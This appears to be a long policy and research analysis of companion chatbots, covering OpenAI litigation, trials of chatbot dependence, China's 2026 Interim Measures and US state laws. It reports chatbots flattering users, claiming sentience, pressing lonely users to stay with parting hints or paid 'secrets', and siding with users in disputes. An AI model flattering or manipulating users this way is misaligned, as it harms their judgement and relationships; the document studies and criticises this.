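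Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI also relies on a free speech defence in the Florida State litigation, and that a victim's widow disputes it. The judge in the Garcia case postponed ruling on the same question.

OpenAI has better evidence than Character.AI offered that its chatbot's replies are protected speech. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave, so the company can argue that replies consistent with it result from human choices about expression. But the Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI says it did not intend the replies that fuelled users' anger. Under Justice Barrett's reasoning, the replies plaintiffs object to most would then have the weakest claim to protection.

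The First Amendment defence also depends on what a plaintiff asks for. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so if calling ChatGPT safe is misleading, a court could order OpenAI to stop without deciding whether ChatGPT's replies are speech. An order that ChatGPT must challenge angry users more often would be much more vulnerable to the defence, because the state would be choosing which opinion users hear about their anger.

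### Trials of chatbot use

Research trials can show whether the mechanism alleged in a lawsuit is plausible and how often it might operate, but they cannot determine what ChatGPT did to the person in that case.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised study, reported by Fang, Liu and colleagues in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

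People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended conversations, but tended to depend on the chatbot less. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and dependent than text users, though this advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all groups, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

The study assigned participants to groups at random, but they chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, so the results on heavy use do not establish causation. Every group also had a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether using one is better or worse than using none. It is therefore weak evidence either way on whether ChatGPT makes people dependent.

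In a companion analysis, OpenAI ran automated classifiers on more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Emotional use was rare overall and concentrated in a small group of heavy users, so an average across all users could hide harm to that group.

Later trials changed the chatbot's manner directly, which is closer to what the lawsuits allege. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They tested the versions on 3,532 people for up to four weeks. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions appealing at first and enjoyed them less over time, yet they grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use did not detectably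 improve their mental or social health.

These trials are better evidence than the OpenAI and MIT study that a company's design choices can produce attachment, because the researchers randomly assigned the degree of relationship-seeking. Moderately relationship-seeking versions had the strongest effect, so removing only the most gushing replies might not reduce attachment much. The trials did not measure whether anyone's life worsened enough to count as emotional dependence.

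### Chat logs from people who were harmed

The most alarming figures come from a study of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Ifländer and colleagues cite it as an analysis of over 391,000 conversations, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* by Moore and colleagues reports 391,562 messages, about 20,600 per person. One conversation can contain hundreds of messages, so the number of conversations is probably much smaller.

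Moore and colleagues found many of the participants through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others through news stories about delusions. They sorted the messages using 28 categories. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and were sycophantic in more than 70%. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations.

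These logs record harmful exchanges in detail, which a survey can't do. They don't show how common such exchanges are, because the researchers chose people whose conversations had gone badly. The study also had no comparison group of satisfied users, whose chatbots may have been nearly as sycophantic. If so, sycophancy alone would not explain why these 19 people came to harm. The link between long conversations and delusions also doesn't prove that long conversations cause delusions, since delusional users may prolong their conversations.

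### How OpenAI counts unhealthy attachment

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress or attachment in a given week. The approximate numbers of people below are based on the 800 million weekly users the company reported that month.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
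| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's suicidal thoughts. Many people have such thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and some people who already have them will tell a chatbot because it is available. In court, the figures are more useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew.

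These estimates are also uncertain, because small errors can greatly distort the measured rate of something rare. If the software wrongly flagged one user in every 1,000, those errors would make up two-thirds of a measured rate of 0.15%. If it missed quiet or ambiguous cases, the estimate would be too low. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

Attachment is also hard to judge because there is no agreed point at which it becomes unhealthy. OpenAI looks for signs that a user is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This resembles the usual definition of emotional dependence, but somebody has to decide when attachment comes at the expense of these things. If a housebound widower talks to ChatGPT every evening, his messages could look much the same whether he gave up his friends for it or had none left when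 he started.

With help from clinicians, OpenAI wrote guidelines describing good and bad replies in such cases and tested whether its models followed them. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 complied 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the version it replaced. OpenAI estimated that the update had cut bad replies about emotional reliance by roughly 80% in ordinary use. It then added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models.

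That is a real improvement on April 2025, when the company had no such test at launch. A plaintiff might still quote the 50% as evidence of what OpenAI had been selling. The percentages measure agreement with OpenAI's own guidelines, not whether users became less dependent or saw more of their friends. Clinicians who judged replies across the sensitive topics OpenAI studied agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ over what a good reply is.

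In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to real people. In the approved reply, the chatbot thanks the user and says that it is there to add to what other people offer, not to replace them. Most therapists would probably approve, but the reply sets an emotional norm for how much a person should care for a machine. No regulator reviewed that norm before OpenAI applied it to hundreds of millions of people, and users who disagree with it can do little except argue with the chatbot.

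## Laws written for companion chatbots: China, California and New York

OpenAI decided for itself how much attachment to ChatGPT is too much. In China, companies that offer emotional companionship have been accountable to regulators on that question since 15 July 2026, for adult users as well as children. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, but both mainly require companies to tell users they are talking to software and to respond when someone mentions suicide.

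### Which services China covers

China's national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the law firm City-Yuwa, contains a Japanese translation of all 32 articles. Under Article 2, the Measures apply to services that use AI to imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in China "sustained emotional interaction" (translation from Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). This interaction includes care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video.

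The Measures apply whether or not the software infers emotions or uses biometric data. They therefore cover typed conversations, which fall outside the EU's rules on emotion recognition.

Article 2 excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, but only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction. A homework helper could lose its exemption if a student confided in it every evening. The Measures don't define "sustained". In *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, Zhang Ying (2026) asks whether it means daily contact or a stable feeling of being in a relationship. Zhang suggests that the first enforcement case may give companies the clearest guidance. The Measures also don't address foreign providers. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, Latham & Watkins (2026) considers it unlikely that they apply to companies operating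 from abroad.

### Flattery, dependence and manipulation

Article 8 has two bans that concern adults' emotions. A company may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. It also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests.

The first ban comes close to prohibiting sycophancy, but lawyers differ on how to read it. Latham & Watkins lists flattery, dependence and damaged relationships together, which could mean that a regulator must show all three. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats damage to relationships as an alternative to dependence. If a regulator must show all three, the ban would not cover a chatbot that flatters users and makes them dependent on it without damaging their relationships.

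The second ban resembles the EU's prohibition on manipulative AI but doesn't require "significant" harm. An app that talked a grieving user into an expensive subscription might breach the Chinese rule without meeting the European threshold.

Article 10 bars companies from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. A regulator could look for evidence of such goals in internal documents, for example a bonus plan that rewards a product team for lengthening conversations. Companies must also be able to warn users about excessive dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries.

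Article 19 is easier to apply because the regulator does not have to prove that anyone has become dependent. When a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there. Julian De Freitas tested a parting hint in which a companion says it has one more thing to tell the user. In China, this would probably be unlawful if the user had typed a recognised exit word.

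### Crises, children and data

If a user shows extreme emotion, Article 13 requires the service to respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly about to attempt self-harm or suicide, or if they face or have suffered a major financial loss, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires the company to collect details such as the user's age and a contact at registration.

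The duty to calm people also requires the company to decide which feelings are extreme, but the Measures give it no way to distinguish a dangerous emotional state from an appropriate one. A user sobbing after a parent's funeral, for example, is showing strong emotion that fits the occasion.

Article 14 forbids companies to offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, relative or other intimate relationship. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service the Measures cover. Companies must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block characters and limit spending. The concern is partly that children will withdraw from other people. Xinhua reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI.

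Article 16 lets users copy or delete their chat histories. Companies need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations, and generally need clear consent to give conversations to anyone else. Under such a rule, the buyer of Character.AI's platform probably could not have relied on a court order alone to receive its users' chats. Article 20 requires advance notice, if possible, when a service closes. If it also covered major changes, it might have helped the Replika users who lost their companions' old personalities.

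### Assessment and penalties

A company must send the provincial internet regulator a safety assessment when it launches a companion service or adds related features. It must also do so when new technology substantially changes the service, when the service passes 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when there is a risk to national security or the public interest. The assessment includes training data, crisis response, time spent on the service, users' ages, and complaints. App stores must check the assessment before listing an app.

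Just Security notes that emotional dependence is not a separate item in the assessment. A company can report how long people use its app without measuring whether they have stopped seeing friends, though the latter would be better evidence of whether the company was obeying Article 8.

When no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses to correct a breach, or the breach is serious, regulators can close the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers life or health and someone is harmed. A large company could easily pay these fines, but losing the service would cost it far more.

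### The first months in China

The biggest platforms withdrew their companions before regulators had to order them to. Tencent's Yuanbao removed its user-facing AI agents on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, closed theirs on 15 July. Here an "agent" is a character with a chosen personality, which users could build themselves, rather than software that carries out office tasks. The ordinary assistants stayed online.

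*ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba cited uncertainty about the rules, since regulators had not published detailed standards. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), explains that users had built too many agents for the platforms to check one by one. An agent made for studying could turn into a companion through its memory of earlier conversations, so closing the whole feature was safer.

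The closures hurt some users. In *‘I still miss him’*, Fu (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Others had modelled companions on dead relatives. Doubao gave about twelve days' notice and kept the data available until 15 October, but users could not continue their conversations with a saved transcript.

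Many people moved to specialist apps, including ByteDance's own Maoxiang, and rivals advertised to attract them. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) tested several such apps as the Measures took effect. The apps' AI labels were often in small grey text that was hard to see against the background. After about ten exchanges on one app, Xingye, a notice said that a character had recorded new secrets, possibly about the user, which cost about 4 yuan to read. This trick relies on the same curiosity as De Freitas's hint, but here the company earns money from it directly.

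The rules for children worked unevenly. Maoxiang's minor mode left only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. But according to Just Security, the app's privacy policy did not require age checks, and on apps that do check, children can register with an adult's identity number.

Enforcement so far has mostly concerned sexual content and minors. Southern Metropolis Daily quotes an analyst who says Shanghai's regulator has removed 14,000 unlawful AI agents. In May, before the Measures applied, Hangzhou officials had the app EchoMe taken off sale for corrections after the newspaper found that children could skip its youth mode with one tap. In July the national regulator began a four-month campaign to protect minors online, which targets AI characters that produce suggestive content. No regulator is known to have punished a company for flattery or induced dependence.

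The withdrawal of the largest platforms shows that the Measures can change products quickly. But it isn't evidence that people became less dependent, because many switched to other apps and there is no known published study of what happened to them.

### California and New York

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human features and sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or technical help. It also excludes some voice assistants, as well as video-game characters that stick to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex.

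New York's definition depends more on design. A system counts as an AI companion only if it is designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations or preferences to personalise its replies, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

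New York's law also mentions "emotional recognition algorithms" among the technologies a companion may use, and defines them to include software that detects emotion in text. Unlike the EU AI Act, it treats inferring emotion from words and from faces as the same kind of activity, though it does not forbid either.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | All users | Users who could reasonably be misled, and all known minors | All users, at the start of a conversation but no more than daily |
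| Reminder during long use | Every two hours, for everyone | Every three hours, for known minors | Every three hours, for everyone |
| Response to suicidal thoughts | Intervention, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact if danger is clear | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service |
| Ban on inducing dependence | Yes | No | No |
| Who enforces | Regulators | People injured by a breach | The state attorney general |

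Under California's SB 243, a company may not run a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and it must publish details of the protocol. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it referred users to crisis services, without including personal information.

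Anyone who can show that a breach of SB 243 injured them can sue for an injunction and for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. That daily maximum is roughly equal to the maximum ordinary fine under China's Measures.

An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. The legislature dropped that provision, the closest in the bill to China's ban on inducing dependence.

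### Other states and Washington

Oregon and Washington go somewhat further for children. From 1 January 2027, their laws restrict manipulative tactics aimed at minors, including reward loops and messages in which a chatbot acts as though the user were abandoning it. Connecticut also added rules on companion chatbots in 2026. For adults, Just Security finds no American statute comparable to China's general ban on inducing dependence. State laws on AI therapy cover some of the same conversations, but mainly when the product offers therapy.

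In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit harm to children and teenagers, and tell users and parents about the risks. The agency used its power to study an industry, so the orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Nearly a year later, according to Just Security, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

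The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. Congress is not known to have passed it or any other law specifically on companion chatbots. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws. It also called for federal legislation that would override many state AI laws but spare those on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law. If Congress passed such legislation with that exemption, California's rules for minors would probably survive, but New York's law, which protects users of every age, would be at greater risk of being overridden.

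### A failing marriage under three laws

Suppose a woman talks to a general-purpose chatbot for an hour every night after her husband goes to bed. At first she asked it for recipes. Now it remembers the couple's arguments, asks how dinner went, and usually agrees that her husband is cold and she deserves better. She knows it is software and has never mentioned suicide. After three months, she has stopped telling her sister about the marriage because the chatbot is easier to talk to.

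Under China's Measures, her conversations look like sustained emotional interaction. The company could reply that its assistant has no invented personality and doesn't imitate a person. Doubao and Qwen seem to have relied on a similar distinction when they removed their characters and kept their assistants. But the exclusion for question answering doesn't cover sustained emotional interaction, so a regulator could reasonably apply the Measures to her conversations.

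If the Measures apply, the company must tell her that she is talking to AI and remind her again if it detects excessive dependence. The two-hour reminder would never appear, because she stops after one hour. Article 8 is more useful, because the chatbot's constant agreement may count as excessive flattery and she has withdrawn from her sister. The regulator would still need to show that the chatbot caused the withdrawal, since people in unhappy marriages often withdraw from their families.

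Suppose she then leaves her husband. The ban on emotional manipulation applies only if her decision was unreasonable and harmed her interests. An official would have to judge whether she should have stayed, perhaps using only the chatbot's one-sided record of the marriage.

California's law probably covers the chatbot, because the definition depends on what the system is capable of, and this one meets her social needs across many conversations and is not used only for work or customer service. But the law requires very little of the company in her case. The company need not notify her that the chatbot is a machine, because she isn't misled about that, and it need not remind her to take breaks, because she is an adult. It must have a suicide protocol, but she has given it no reason to use one.

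In New York, the first dispute would be over whether the chatbot's design brings it under the law. It remembers her and discusses her private life, and "How did dinner go?" may count as an unprompted emotional question if it is really about the marriage. The company would say that it designed and marketed the chatbot for research and everyday efficiency. She already knows that she is not talking to a human, but if the company lost, it would have to tell her so at the start of each night's conversation.

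Neither American law covers the advice the chatbot gives. It could tell her every night for a year that her resentment was justified, and the company would comply with both laws if it gave any required notices and had a working suicide protocol.

### Detecting distress without watching everyone

A company can't respond to a user's suicidal thoughts unless it detects them. All three laws therefore encourage emotion inference, or something close to it, and China's Measures require more of it because they also cover extreme emotion and dependence. To notice that the woman has become dependent, the company would need to examine when and how often she talks to the chatbot, and what she says about her sister.

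Privacy rules, by contrast, discourage companies from monitoring users' emotions. The GDPR requires them to collect no more data than they need, and Illinois bars licensed therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions. A company operating in several places may have to monitor users for despair under one law and justify that monitoring under another.

A detector's errors matter more when the response to an alert is more intrusive. OpenAI estimates that about 1,500 of every million weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a detector found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented for illustration), it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so only about 12% of its alerts would be right.

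An alert that only displays a helpline number will waste a few seconds for most of the 9,985, but one that leads to a call to an emergency contact can do serious harm. The woman may well have named her husband as that contact. A false alarm could reveal to him that she has been discussing him every night, which could put her in danger if he is violent. China's Measures require the company to protect users' privacy when responding to risks, but make no exception for a contact who may be part of the danger.

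Zhang Ying adds that a dependent user and one who enjoys long philosophical discussions can look alike in behavioural data. Detecting dependence more accurately might mean reading more of each conversation, which would be more intrusive. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that Chinese law uses too narrow a criterion to identify vulnerable groups and should consider users' mental condition. That change would protect some adults whom the age-based rules miss, but companies would have to ask about users' mental health or infer it.

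The conflict is easier to manage if the law limits what a company may do with an inference. The law could allow a chatbot to infer despair to offer help, but require the company to delete the inference quickly and forbid using it for advertising or to decide when to offer a paid upgrade. A human could review an alert before anyone phoned a relative. The California and New York companion laws do not set such limits, although general privacy law may restrict some uses.

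### Whether reminders work

Legislators like reminders because companies can add them cheaply and regulators can check them easily. There is little direct evidence that reminders reduce emotional dependence on chatbots, and no known long-term trial has compared companion chatbot users who receive the required reminders with those who don't.

The reminders also appear too rarely to reach many heavy users. Someone who used Character.AI for its average of two hours a day would never see a three-hour reminder, and would see China's two-hour reminder only by using the app without a break. The text of China's rule applies that reminder to all continuous use, though Latham & Watkins describe it as a measure for people who show signs of dependence. Even if it applies to everyone, the woman in the example could spend 30 hours a month with the chatbot without triggering it.

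Telling people that a chatbot is a machine may also fail to address the problem, because many attached users already know it. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that such messages could distress isolated people by reminding them that the companion they rely on isn't real. They did not test this in a trial, but their argument is a good reason to test reminders before requiring chatbots to show them to people in distress.

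Stricter limits on other products have also had disappointing results. Zendle, Flick and colleagues examined about 7 billion hours of play from around the time China restricted minors' gaming in 2019, and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). Their data did not separate children from adults, so a fall among children could have gone unnoticed. The result is still a reason not to expect much from a pop-up that users can close.

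Reminders might do more if they addressed a particular tactic. For example, a message explaining that apps sometimes use parting hints to keep people talking could be more useful than another statement that the chatbot is not human. Regulators could ask large companies to show different messages to randomly chosen groups of users and compare how many in each group log off and how many return to their friends.

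### Vague rules and official values

China's most ambitious rules are also its vaguest. According to Southern Metropolis Daily, Zhang Linghan thinks the hardest problem is deciding when a company must intervene, because there is no measurable threshold for inducing addiction or for a user's emotional crisis. A standards official quoted in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026) agreed that the supervisory measures need more detail. Until they have it, a cautious company has an incentive to remove a service that helps some lonely adults.

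Precise rules have a different weakness, since companies can design around them. If the law defined dependence as three hours of use a day, an app could aim for two hours and fifty minutes. Legal Daily's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) makes a good case for looking at the whole relationship, because messages that are each lawful can add up to emotional manipulation. The failing marriage is an example, since no single expression of sympathy in it is objectionable. A reasonable compromise would be a general ban on inducing dependence, with published examples and, except in serious cases, a warning before any penalty.

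State control is a more serious objection. Article 8, which restricts flattery, also bans content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", an official term for unwelcome accounts of the past. Training data must conform to those values too. Regulators can therefore use the Measures to control what a chatbot says about politics as well as to examine its emotional influence.

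Official values may affect private advice as well. Fu reports that many Chinese people suspect the government wants women to leave their AI boyfriends and have children. No public evidence shows that this motivated the Measures, and the concern about mental health is well documented. But a government that wants more marriages and births has an interest in what a chatbot tells an unhappy wife, and a ban on encouraging "unreasonable" decisions lets its officials act on that interest.

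In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) compares the draft Measures with the New York and California laws and sees different assumptions about users. American law treats adults as responsible for the relationships they choose and intervenes mainly in extreme cases, while China assumes that users are vulnerable and builds social values into the design. The American approach gives users more freedom, but it also lets companies decide what their chatbots endorse.

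A US state that copied China's ban on excessive flattery would face the same First Amendment problem as a court order telling ChatGPT to challenge angry users. Disclosure rules are safer, since US courts are more willing to let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. A rule that a chatbot must let users leave would fall somewhere in between. A company could defend a chatbot's "Please don't go" as protected speech, but the state could answer that the rule protects the user's decision to leave and takes no position on what they were discussing.

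## How chatbots influence what users think they should feel

No companion-chatbot law in China, California or New York specifies how a chatbot should answer an ordinary question about a family quarrel. Suppose a user writes that their sister sold their late mother's piano without asking. The two haven't spoken for a week, and the user asks, "Am I right to be this angry?" The chatbot has only the user's account, which doesn't explain why the sister sold the piano. It could still answer in several ways, and each would convey a norm about what the user should feel, which Hochschild called a feeling rule.

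| Type of answer | Example | Norm it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | "Of course you're furious. It was your mother's piano too." | A loss like this is reason enough for anger |
| Reframing | "She may have wanted to spare you a painful job." | Anger should wait until you have considered the other person's motives |
| Suggesting therapy | "A therapist could help you work through this." | Anger this strong is a problem to treat |
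| Refusal | "Only you can decide how you should feel." | Nobody else is entitled to judge a feeling |

Any of these could be good advice. Validation fits if the sister knew what the piano meant to the user, and reframing fits if the user had left her to clear the house alone. But the chatbot would be choosing an answer before it had enough information to tell which was true.

Suggesting therapy is kind, but it turns attention from what the sister did to what might be wrong with the user, who may need half the money from the sale more than therapy. Language models often give this sort of advice. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' answers to personal questions with people's answers to the same questions. On average, 53% of the models' answers offered only ways to cope with the situation or think about it, and no way to change it, compared with 17% of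 the people's answers.

The refusal gives an angry user no reason to be less angry, even though it looks neutral. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

A chatbot could instead ask what the sister said when the user confronted her. Even that question implies that anger should depend on the facts, but most people accept that norm, and the user still decides whether the anger is justified. Every answer implies some norm about what to feel, but some answers leave the user much less to decide.

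### Where the norms come from

Language models learn about anger between siblings from the advice columns, novels and forum arguments in their training text. Some cultures supply far more of that text than others. Chavan and colleagues warn that emotional AI can encode the norms of dominant cultures. Advice to "set boundaries" with a sister might sound ordinary to an American but strange to someone whose family expects the eldest child to deal with a parent's belongings.

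Training text also links emotions to kinds of people. In 2024, Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked five language models to answer as a man or a woman and name the emotion that an event such as a serious argument with a loved one would cause. The models tended to attribute anger to men and sadness to women. A related study that year found that models stereotyped the feelings of Hindus and Buddhists and often refused to attribute emotions to Jews and Muslims.

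Ifländer and colleagues, who include Plaza-del-Arco, connect such results with "emotional injustice", in which others repeatedly misread a group's feelings and so deny those feelings legitimacy. They also cite work from 2025 on models that misattribute emotions to whole demographic groups. A chatbot might tell a woman who asked about the piano that she sounded hurt, but tell a man who typed the same words that he had every right to be angry. The 2024 studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are a good reason to test current models but don't show how current models behave.

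The people who rate replies during training add another norm, roughly that the user is right. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the preference datasets developers use for training reward replies that follow this norm. The 11 models tested validated the user's feelings or point of view in 72% of answers to general requests for advice, compared with 22% for people.

A model might validate a user because it has learned a moral view that happens to favour them. To separate that from sycophancy, ELEPHANT used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the community had judged not to be at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's side, and the 11 models judged both versions. On average, they cleared both parties in 48% of the disputes. Likewise, the chatbot could tell the sister that she was right to sell the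 piano if she asked, whereas a model with a firm norm about family property would side with only one party to the dispute.

One weakness of the test is that a story retold from the wrongdoer's side may leave out what made the act wrong. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) extended the test to DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, and found that the model sided with both parties less often. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* reports that moral sycophancy depends on the context and the subject.

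Developers also write down how they want their models to treat people. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything" and may politely push back. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a later change that made explicit that the model should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a pledge to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or time on the site.

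Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should not flatter users or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the user having other support too. It should be engaging in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user's wellbeing is.

The two companies agree about flattery but guide their models differently. OpenAI asks its model to protect the user's relationships, which favours making peace with the sister. That would be poor advice if she had been taking things from the family for years. Anthropic's comparison with a trusted person leaves more to the model's judgement, so compliance would be harder for outsiders to check. Neither approach settles when anger at a sister is justified. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, as OpenAI found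 with the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew.

A company that builds a product on one of these models can change how the model responds to users with a few paragraphs of instructions. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in conversations where software played a user who pressed a view over five messages. Another model scored the replies separately for sycophancy and for coldness, meaning a failure to acknowledge the user's feelings and choices accurately and respectfully. The researchers tried ordinary instructions, instructions to put accuracy first, and instructions to be both accurate and warm.

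| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less | 24.9% | 0.9% |

These figures come from conversations designed to provoke each fault, so they overstate how often it occurs in ordinary use. The researchers also tuned the third set of instructions to their own scoring rules. But the differences are large enough to show that a company can choose how much its chatbot flatters people. Both faults were most common in conversations about family and friends, and 94% of the sycophantic lapses came after the first reply. The user with the piano might get a balanced first answer, then a flattering third one after insisting.

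### What one flattering conversation does

In their 2026 paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate averaged 48 percentage points higher. The Decoder gives a range of 38 to 55 points across the models. These rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, about 885 of 3,027 replies for a typical model. Most of the models' replies therefore gave no clear verdict, but those that did usually favoured the user.

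The models were less generous, though still lenient, when the user had behaved badly. They sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 disputes where Reddit users had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. Reddit users' verdicts are a weak moral standard, but the researchers report that the result held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. In the other, they discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour, then asked how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table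 shows the difference endorsement made, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a disapproving one. Neither the tone of the reply nor the belief that a person had written it made a detectable difference to either rating in the table. Participants rated the endorsing replies as better advice, and some described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

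These effects are large for so little text, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. The other chatbot disapproved of people's behaviour, so the difference combines the effects of praise and criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

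The studies don't contradict each other, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right. Together they suggest that part of the benefit in the first study came from being challenged. A flattering chatbot may leave the user about as angry with the sister as an impartial one would, while a critical one might prompt the user to call her. Nobody tracked whether participants made such calls. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on both studies, so a replication by a separate team would be valuable.

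### Warning people about flattery

A warning might help if flattery works because people mistake it for a fair opinion. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners. The first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing.

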